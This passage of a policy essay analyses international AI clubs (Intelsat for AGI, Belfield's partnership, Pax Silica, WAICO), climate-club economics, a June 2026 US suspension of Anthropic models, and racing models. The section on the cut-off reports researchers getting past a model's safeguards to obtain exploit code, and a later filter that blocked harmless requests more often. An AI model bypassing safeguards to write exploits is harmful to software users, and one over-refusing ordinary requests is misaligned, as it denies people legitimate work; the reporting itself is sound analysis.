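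The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of just under 1.9% each. Later members and companies could buy another 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to states that accept the project's limits on training, half in equal shares and half according to population. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity and receive the same proportion of the profits. Members would also get the right to buy frontier chips.

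Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have none, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions should secure most of the benefits of an international project, while leaving the United States to run it from day to day.

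The founders' votes are a more reliable check on the United States than the two-thirds majority. If companies bought the whole 23% and only states' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds without any partner. Under the main proposal, it would still need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so the United States' partners would be much safer with the main proposal's version.

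Refusing an applicant willing to invest and obey the rules would count as a major decision, which makes admission the default. Washington would need the support of five other founders to keep China out, while the other founders could never reach the two-thirds needed to keep out a state that Washington wanted. A rule like this would limit the favouritism that Davis describes, though only for the member with the most votes.

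Forethought presumes the United States would not accept China as a founding member, so it leaves China out of the founding group but would encourage it to join later. To make that more likely, it also leaves out Taiwan, which could apply later too. Joining looks like a poor trade for China, which would have to ask permission for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations in return for a minority share. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it would fall short of the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision. As the leading rival of the United States, China seems unlikely to accept these terms unless it expects to lose the race.

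The club would need Taiwan from its first day. Forethought counts priority access to cutting-edge chips among the main benefits for the United States, and hopes TSMC would expand production. Taiwan might supply the chips anyway because it depends on the United States for its defence. A better compromise might be a supply contract that guarantees Taiwan access to the model and a share of the profits, without making it a founder.

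Much of the rest of the proposal protects the other founders against the United States. Half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and leaders of all the founding states could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy better than a running model, because the chips need unencrypted weights to run it. An American government might therefore get the weights if it took over its half of the data centres while the model was running.

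Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. The coalition could offer money and talent, and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply it to China instead. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress that it does not plan to continue, and says many of the specifics are probably wrong. It worries mainly that the arrangement would be unusual, that bureaucracy would worsen decisions, and that a single project would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. It calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population but possibly the only feasible alternative to a single nation deciding everything. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent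 terms due within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership closer to the F-35 programme than to Intelsat. It would work with leading American AI companies and include democratic allies from NATO, East Asia and the Five Eyes. The proposal differs from Intelsat for AGI mainly in how it treats China and Taiwan and how much say it gives allies.

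| | Intelsat for AGI | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Can apply later | Among the first partners |
| China | Can join later | Cannot join, but could make agreements with the partnership |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States, after consulting allies |
| Data centres | Half in the United States | In the United States |
| Companies | Can buy shares without votes | Partners and investors |

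Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. Earlier scientific projects could include rivals because their results had few military uses, but frontier AI has many, and the risk of espionage is high. Belfield differs most clearly here from Forethought, which would offer China shares to reduce the danger of leaving it out.

Allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would bring chipmaking, talent and electricity. Belfield also argues that they would make the project safer, because the American government would have to discuss its plans and the evidence for them with others. China might also feel less threatened, because persuading several allied governments to join a surprise attack and keeping the plan secret would be harder than if the American government ordered one alone. This is plausible, but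 Kydd's argument about NATO suggests that China might still see a growing group of American allies as a threat.

The first drawback of including allies is that the United States would have to share decisions and benefits. Belfield considers one vote per state, consensus, and votes weighted by funding, and finds that each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies would therefore have no formal votes, but they could raise objections and ultimately leave. The threat of leaving gives much more leverage to a state that supplies essential equipment than to one that has contributed only money and cannot get it back.

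The second drawback of admitting foreign partners is the security risk. The usual example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But Belfield points out that several Americans spied on the same project, so excluding foreigners would not have kept it secret. American security agencies would protect the partnership's data centres. Staff might face intrusive background checks and limits on foreign travel, which would make recruitment harder and research slower.

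Some of this second problem would exist even without allies. A purely American project would also need background checks to guard against Chinese espionage, and might have to turn away many foreign researchers. Allies add the risk from their own officials and systems, which would be small if they used the model through American data centres. But that arrangement would leave them dependent on Washington, and it would be hard to persuade them to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it.

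### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two existing coalitions admit members in very different ways. Neither trains a joint frontier model, so they are better evidence of how governments choose partners than of how well an AI club would work.

Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven signatories, which ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar became the eighth in January 2026, according to MeriTalk, which describes the members as "allied and trusted partners". There were 24 members by late June and 25 by August. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine joined at the June summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax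 Silica AI declaration* (2026) puts the number that week at ten.

States join by signing a declaration, but the group has not admitted every state with a useful industry. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, as saying that the coalition would grow "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". Davis describes this kind of discretion, and the first members fit the theory. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia are treaty allies of the United States, and Israel and Singapore are close security partners. Qatar is aligned with the United States and hosts a large American air base, but it is a monarchy that would fail a test of democratic values.

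The hard cases also suggest that politics matters more than technical merit. According to Asia Times, Taiwan attended the launch only as a special guest, the UAE and the Netherlands took part without signing, and India was left out. The UAE signed a month later. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that by November India was among the partners that had signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains. India's chip industry cannot have changed much in eleven months, so a change in India's relations with Washington more likely explains its inclusion.

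The benefits are modest so far. Helberg named an advanced manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, an industrial zone in the Philippines, and a $50 million aid package for Panama to introduce an AI logistics platform called Pax Pass. The National (2026) reports that Pax Pass is for partners that ship AI products through Panama, so it could become a true club good.

A separate American-led statement on AI had 35 signatories by June. MLex reports that it commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government that wanted tight controls on AI might therefore join the supply-chain group but refuse to sign the statement. Keeping the two agreements separate is one way to cooperate with states that disagree about policy.

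The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, started with a broad membership instead. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records 29 founding members on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, including Brazil, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. By November there were 38, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China had just become the first to ratify the founding agreement, so the organisation was still being set up.

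WAICO is open to any state, according to SESEC, and has no test of values. A council makes its decisions and can admit non-members as observers, while a secretariat carries the decisions out. Members can expect training, joint research and help finding suppliers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI. Much of this would be hard to withhold from outsiders, and an organisation that wants Chinese technology to be widely used would have little reason to withhold it.

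SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on ordinary population figures, their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. These members would add little to a joint training run, but they could give Chinese companies customers and help China shape technical standards.

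*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares WAICO's planned design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. The paper rates each on how it admits members and whether it emphasises rights and safety or sovereignty and development. All four bodies that admit members by shared values lean towards rights and safety. Of the four open to every state, three lean towards sovereignty and development, and one is balanced.

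This link may be weaker than the comparison suggests. Guey and colleagues treat an emphasis on openness as a sign that a body belongs on the sovereignty-and-development side of their scale, which probably pushes bodies with open membership in that direction. They also rated WAICO before its launch, from its stated plans, but had negotiated legal texts for several of the others. Still, a link is plausible, because states that disagree about political rights can more readily agree to share training courses than to write rules about those rights.

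The two coalitions overlap in the countries they seek to reach. Kazakhstan was a founder of WAICO, yet Helberg named it among the places where the United States wants young people to benefit from AI. Neither coalition demands enough of its members to make them choose between the two. If a club required members to share secrets or give up their own frontier training, they could not so easily belong to a rival.

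### Is a narrow club legitimate?

The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. The United States, with about 4%, would have most of the votes. Decisions about very capable AI would also affect people outside the founding countries. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

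Belfield defines a legitimate project as one that people widely accept as fair and spreads the benefits of AI broadly. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and the allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. But the ranking does not include a global project, so it shows only that he considers an allied project more legitimate than one run by a single company or government.

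Forethought compares its proposal with a UN-led project and accepts that the UN project would be more legitimate. It prefers the narrower club because it considers a UN project less feasible, more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian governments. It also recognises that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

A club could give every government a seat and still lack the consent of some populations. WAICO's members include Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar, whose citizens have little say in what their governments sign. A club of democracies has a better claim to speak for its members' citizens, though not for people in other countries. Adding members would therefore make a club more legitimate by including more governments, but could make it less legitimate if the new governments don't represent their citizens.

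WAICO can also be open because it has little to lose from a bad member. A government that misuses a training course does far less harm than one that steals the weights of a frontier model. Broad membership would be reckless for the group that guards the weights, but the case for it is much stronger for decisions that directly affect outsiders, such as whether to release a model that could help people build weapons.

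One reasonable compromise would be to give a small group of founders control of training and security, and a larger council some power over releases. The council could include India and the UAE, and perhaps China, without giving any of them access to the weights. Giving every state a veto would let a rival delay the club's models while finishing its own. Requiring a two-thirds vote to block a release would reduce that risk.

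The founders could also publish their conditions for full membership and set a date for reviewing applications. India would then know whether it had to give up its Russian air defences, and the UAE would know which business ties it had to cut. Washington would lose some freedom to reward its friends, which may be why Pax Silica's rules leave so much to discretion.

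## Free riding by outsiders, and the case for shutting them out

If the members of an AI club make a global catastrophe less likely, states outside the club benefit too, whether they were turned away or chose not to join, and even if they contributed nothing. Environmental treaties can also benefit states that don't join, and in economists' standard model of such a treaty, three states join.

### Why clubs that supply a public good stay small

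No court can force a state to honour a treaty, so Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), looked for treaties that states would keep out of self-interest. Such a treaty needs a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, work through a simple version of this model.

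In a simple model, N identical states each choose how much effort to put into a public good. Effort means cutting emissions in a climate treaty, and could mean safety research or giving up risky training runs in an AI club. Each state gains b for every unit of effort that anyone makes, and loses half the square of its own effort. A state acting alone provides b, because beyond that point it would lose more from extra effort than it gains. Members of a coalition of s states maximise their joint payoff, so each provides sb, because each unit of effort is worth sb to the group.

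Now suppose one member leaves and cuts its effort from sb to b. It saves (s² − 1)b²/2 in costs. But it also loses some of the public good, because its own effort falls by (s − 1)b and each of the s − 1 remaining members, who no longer take its welfare into account, cuts back by b. The lost effort was worth 2(s − 1)b² to it. The member therefore stays only if the saving is no larger than the loss, which simplifies to

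s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side equals (s − 1)(s − 3), which is positive for any s above three. The condition does not depend on the number of states in the world, so the limit is three whether there are ten or two hundred.

The table shows the payoffs in a world of ten states, as multiples of b². With no coalition, each state would get 9.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member's gain from leaving |
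|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | – | 31.5 |

All ten states would be far better off in a coalition of ten than in one of three. But any one of them would raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5 by leaving if the other nine stayed.

The nine could threaten to disband if anyone left, which would cut the leaver's payoff to 9.5. But they would have little reason to carry out the threat, since each would get 41.5 by continuing and only 9.5 by disbanding.

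Barrett found that larger coalitions could be stable under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when cooperation achieved little. Dutta and Mateen describe the result as robust to changes in the payoffs.

A limit of three members is less discouraging for AI than for the climate. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but only the United States and China now build frontier models. If a club of middle powers became the third developer, a coalition of three could include every developer that mattered. The model would still apply only if the three were fairly similar, and even then each would be indifferent between staying and leaving. The limit is a more serious problem for an agreement that also needs chip suppliers, or every state that might soon be able to train a frontier model.

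### Penalties and climate clubs

In Barrett's model, a state that leaves the club loses only some of the public good. If a club of s members could also penalise a state for leaving, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain from leaving, which is b²(s² − 4s + 3)/2. A club of ten would therefore need a penalty of at least 31.5b² to keep its members. In a world of ten states, that is almost two-thirds of what each gets from full cooperation.

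A larger club can usually impose a larger penalty, since each member can add its own. If a state leaves a club of s members, each of the s − 1 remaining members needs to impose a penalty of (s − 3)b²/2, which is 3.5b² in a club of ten.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members of a club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff was meant to make staying out expensive, so it would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. No club survived without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, participation was far from complete even with a 10% tariff.

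Participation fell at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rose much faster than the harm a tariff could do. An AI club would face a similar limit. The threat of losing access to the club's model might persuade a state to test its own models before release, but is much less likely to persuade it to give up frontier training.

Unlike many other sanctions, Nordhaus's tariffs raise revenue, and a small tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it by pushing down the price they pay for imports, which gives members some reason to carry out the threat. But both advantages depend on the other side not retaliating. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would require the consent of many of the states that would face the tariffs.

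Dutta and Mateen note that such tariffs appear to violate the World Trade Organization's rule against discriminating between trading partners. They add that the EU's more limited plan to tax the carbon content of imports has already brought threats of retaliation from trading partners and protests from domestic manufacturers. Tariffs make everyone better off only if the threat of them works and nobody has to impose them.

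Their alternative is for members to pay outsiders to do more. In their model, this enlarges the club from three states to about half of all states. With ten states, five members would each provide 5b of effort and pay the other five to provide 6b each, for a total of 55b. The club of three produces 16b, counting the outsiders' own efforts, and full cooperation produces 100b. Both members and outsiders are better off than without the payments.

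When the cost of cutting emissions differs between states, those with the highest costs are the most likely to join, because they gain most from paying others to cut instead. In AI, this suggests that the states with the most to lose from slowing their own development would pay others to slow theirs. Such a deal is harder to police in AI than in emissions, because a state could take the money and train a model in secret.

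### What Intelsat for AGI offers non-members

Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI, a US-led project with nine founders, would reward non-members that agree to stop training frontier models and penalize those that refuse. States that agree would be "in good standing" and receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI-related and AI-generated products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of equity set aside for states in good standing. States that refuse would get none of these benefits, and members would shut them out of all AI-related trade.

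The equity would be worth the most per person in very small states, because half of it goes to states in equal shares. If 150 states with a combined population of five billion shared it, and the project made an annual profit of $100 billion, Indonesia would get about $320 million a year, or just over a dollar a person. Fiji would get about $34 million, or $37 a person.

Nearly every government would find these terms attractive, because it would be promising not to do something it could not do anyway. Indonesia, for example, would give up very little. France and the UAE, which have some prospect of training advanced models, would give up a good deal more, and China would give up the most. The offer is therefore most attractive to the states that matter least to its purpose, and China's decision would depend mainly on the threat.

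The sovereignty promise might be worth more than the money if members were close to building AI that gave them a large military advantage. But it would be the hardest to enforce, since the states relying on it would already have given up the means to resist. They might reasonably ask for protection that did not depend on trust, such as a role in the project's inspections.

### Would members carry out the threat?

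Excluding a state also costs the club's members money, and it may not stop a state that has already decided to train its own model. Suppose that excluding China from AI trade would cost members $50 billion a year in lost sales. If China trained a model despite the threat, members would save that money by not following through. They would exclude China only if doing so still achieved something, such as deterring other states or slowing China down.

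Refusing to sell chips meets this condition, because it slows the rival's training whether or not the rival gives in. Refusing to buy software that Chinese AI helped to write, or to sell China a chatbot for its call centres, mostly just loses business. A threat limited to chips and the machines that make them would therefore be more credible than Forethought's ban on all AI-related trade.

Even the threat to withhold chips has been hard to sustain. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) observes that the United States let Nvidia sell chips to China because of the size of the Chinese market. A ban would also cost some members more than others. The Netherlands would lose far more than New Zealand by joining one, because China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Members could compensate the Netherlands out of the project's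 profits, but they would need to agree on this beforehand.

China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which the chip and defence industries need. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A club could expect similar retaliation, and would be better able to withstand it if it had stockpiled critical minerals first.

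Withdrawing access to a model is an easier threat to carry out because it takes effect at once and the club can reverse it if the state gives in. In June 2026, the United States showed that it could withdraw access quickly, but that doing so could cause considerable trouble at home.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to find and repair flaws in important software. The EU had recently negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

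On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Since Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it shut both models down for everyone.

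The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right about Kimi, the order could not have kept this ability from anyone, since Kimi's weights were free to download.

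The government's main aim may not have been to exclude foreigners. Shamir thinks it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. Anthropic had also recently clashed with the Pentagon. The episode is therefore better evidence of what the US government can do to foreign users than of what it would do to enforce a club's rules.

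The shutdown drew an immediate reaction abroad. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions (Chandler 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*). According to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter within a week asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

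The US government lifted its controls in stages, starting with access for American institutions. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to more than 100 of them, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Four days later, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity.

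Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to readmit international partners.

At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

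### What other states learned

Allies learned that they could lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. None of the fifteen partner countries with new access to Mythos had broken any rule. This would worry a state thinking of joining a US-led club. A threat of exclusion works only if states believe that complying will preserve their access.

Forethought's proposal would require six of the nine founders to agree to decisions about deploying a model, which might have prevented a sudden cut-off. But an American export order would bind any American company that ran the model for the project. The treaty would need to stop the United States from overriding the project this way. The other founders would be safer still if some of them could keep the model running from their own data centres.

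The damage to Europe was small because the order lasted less than three weeks and European users had alternatives. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as Fable, remained available, and that the best open-weight models were only months behind. The same order might have been much more harmful if European governments had already built American models deeply into public services or critical infrastructure. Ross Douthat argues in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) that if economies come to depend on models that American companies make and Washington regulates, the US government can switch those models off.

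The order hurt American companies too. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice. This gives foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere or keep a second supplier. The order also kept foreign staff from using the models they were helping to build, and Shamir argues that leaving it in place would have been close to telling Anthropic to stop developing new models.

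It is too early to tell how far other states will go to reduce their dependence. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the restrictions helped AI developers in Asia, and expects Europe to gradually move its national security data to its own systems. It notes that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, though such a decision probably took much longer than the few weeks of the Fable dispute. European governments built Ariane in response to American control of satellite launches, but they needed years and a clear goal.

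### What outsiders can do

The cheapest response to exclusion is to download an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that the best one was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. A government using AI to translate documents or answer tax questions would hardly notice the difference. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. A few months could matter a great deal there, because a defender with the older model may miss flaws that an attacker with the newer one can find.

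Shutting out allies can also hurt the members in this area. A bank in Frankfurt uses much of the same software as one in New York, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach the other. The club would be safer if both banks could use its best model to find flaws. It could scan the software itself and send outsiders the repairs, without letting them use the model freely.

Outsiders can also copy a better model through distillation, but they need access to it. Cutting a state off makes distillation harder, though the state can still collect the model's answers through foreign companies or false accounts. Forethought's offer of cheap access would make distillation easier, so the restrictions on that access would need to include limits on bulk use, which might annoy honest customers.

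An excluded state could also try to steal the weights. Suppose they are worth 10 to it, and an attempt uses resources worth 1 and has a 30% chance of success. A state with no access to the model expects to gain 2, so it tries. A state in good standing has access worth 4 and would lose it if caught. If it is caught whenever it fails, it expects 2 from trying and 4 from not trying, so it does not try. Forethought similarly argues for treating outsiders well, because those who benefit from the arrangement have less reason to spy, race or threaten the project. Sharing safety knowledge could serve the same purpose. The argument is weaker for a state that expects to escape detection or wants the weights mainly for military use.

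States that control part of the supply chain can threaten to withhold it. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export regime for frontier AI would be credible without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, among others, because of their role in making chips. Forethought makes all four founders, partly because excluding them would be dangerous. It also lists more extreme threats that outsiders might make, including closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on American projects, cyberattacks and even strikes on data centres.

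Supply-chain threats also hurt the states that carry them out. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines in American factories, it would harm one of its most valuable companies and risk losing American protection. The threat is therefore more useful for securing a promise of access in advance than for regaining access after a cut-off.

Europe might gain leverage more quickly by renting out computing power. Shamir reports that Anthropic had to limit its paying customers' use at peak hours in March 2026, and by May had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a data centre owned by its competitor xAI. A company that short of chips would be reluctant to upset a government that hosted many of them. Hosting would have given Washington more to lose by issuing the order, but it would not have kept Fable running in June, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever its servers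 were.

The most ambitious response is to form a rival club. Forethought calls this an "Airbus for AGI" and suggests that smaller democracies could use it as a threat, saying they would cut corners to catch up or sell the resulting weights to China. Cost is a serious obstacle. Shamir notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, while the EU had scaled down its plans for AI gigafactories. Shamir suggests that middle powers coordinate how they test models and monitor incidents, while slowly building leverage by adopting common purchasing standards and investing in one another's industries. A more ambitious step would be to pool their purchasing and build something together, as several European governments did with the Eurofighter.

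A rival club could weaken the threat of exclusion without reaching the frontier. If it produced a model three months behind the leaders and promised never to withdraw it, a cautious government might prefer that model to a better one that Washington could switch off. But free Chinese models already offer much of this, so the club would have to persuade governments that its model was safer to rely on.

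### When exclusion hurts

Exclusion hurts outsiders more the further they lag behind and the faster the frontier moves. Suppose, as in the alliance example, that a state values a model of quality Q at v ln Q, and that quality doubles every year. The state loses 0.17v if it is three months behind, 0.38v if it is six and a half months behind, and 1.39v if it is two years behind. If quality doubled every three months, the state would lose 0.69v from a three-month lag, four times as much.

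Winter-Levy and colleagues use two similar variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium, to define four futures for middle powers. The table uses their names for these futures, but its judgments about exclusion follow from the two variables.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage: exclusion hardly matters | Tiered Access: exclusion hurts, but outsiders have time to catch up |
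| Fast progress | Transform or Die: outsiders can get nearly the same models, and slow adoption is the greater danger | Chokepoint World: exclusion hurts most |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and their lead grows because better models need ever more computing power. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the US government to restrict access more aggressively in that case, especially as models gain cyber and military abilities well beyond those of Mythos. Allies might lobby for a tiered system in which their government agencies kept some access, but the public would lose most of it.

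They recommend that middle powers look for supply-chain leverage now, because it would be useful in almost every future, especially the dangerous ones. Governments that wait until they are sure which future they are in may be too late to build it. The advice suits the Netherlands and South Korea better than Portugal, which would probably have to join a bloc to gain comparable leverage.

Progress in late 2026 is fast, and open-weight models lag the frontier by a short time for most purposes but by about twice as long in cybersecurity. The world is therefore closest to Transform or Die for ordinary uses of AI, and has moved some way towards Chokepoint World for hacking and cyber defence. A club that denied outsiders everything would gain little leverage from most of the ban, and its own companies would lose customers. It would do better to withhold advanced chips and its most capable cyber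 models, and sell the rest to any state that accepted its safety rules.

If the premium grew, the threat of exclusion would be enough to hold together a much larger club. But outsiders would then have the strongest reasons to steal the model or cut off its supplies, so the club would need to offer them acceptable terms before the gap opened.

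## Whether more developers intensify racing: the models

A state excluded from an AI club may start its own project, and the club may itself be a new developer. Either would add a competitor and might intensify racing, which means giving up safety or caution to reach an AI capability before rivals. In most economic models of the race, adding developers increases the danger. The exceptions depend on what developers know about one another and whether they can learn from one another's accidents.

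### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models still use it as a reference point.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety, because giving up every precaution raises a team's c − s by at most 1.

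A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains seε/µ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

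1 − µ/(en)

if µ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise.

With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A shortcut improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

The number of teams and their enmity enter the formula only as a product. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, and five with an enmity of 0.2 would take every precaution. Several friendly developers could therefore be safer than two hostile ones. But the formula assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, whereas members of an AI club might trust one another and still fear China.

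### When more teams make the race safer

The number of teams can have the opposite effect if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, first when capability matters little and enmity is high, then when capability matters a lot and enmity is moderate.

| What teams know | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | µ = 6, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
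|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When teams know only their own capability, teams with a capability of at least en − e + 1 take full precautions, and weaker teams take fewer. With e = 0.5, this threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so having more rivals makes a team of given ability more reckless. But the most capable team always wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team falls below the threshold. With µ = 6, the chance of this is (1/4)², or about 6%, for two teams and (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, for five. In those cases, the best of five also tends to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, so its average risk of disaster is 1/6 instead of 1/3. The overall risk of disaster is therefore 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

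This exception holds only when ability matters a great deal. At the same enmity, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% with two teams and 72% with five.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends only on the gap between the two most capable teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

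For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the two highest capabilities are 5 and 4.6. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A newcomer with a capability of 3 changes nothing. One with 4.8 halves the gap between the top two teams and raises the risk to 60%. One with 5.6 leads by enough to take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. On average across all possible draws, extra teams narrow the gap, so five teams are more dangerous than two in the bottom row of the table.

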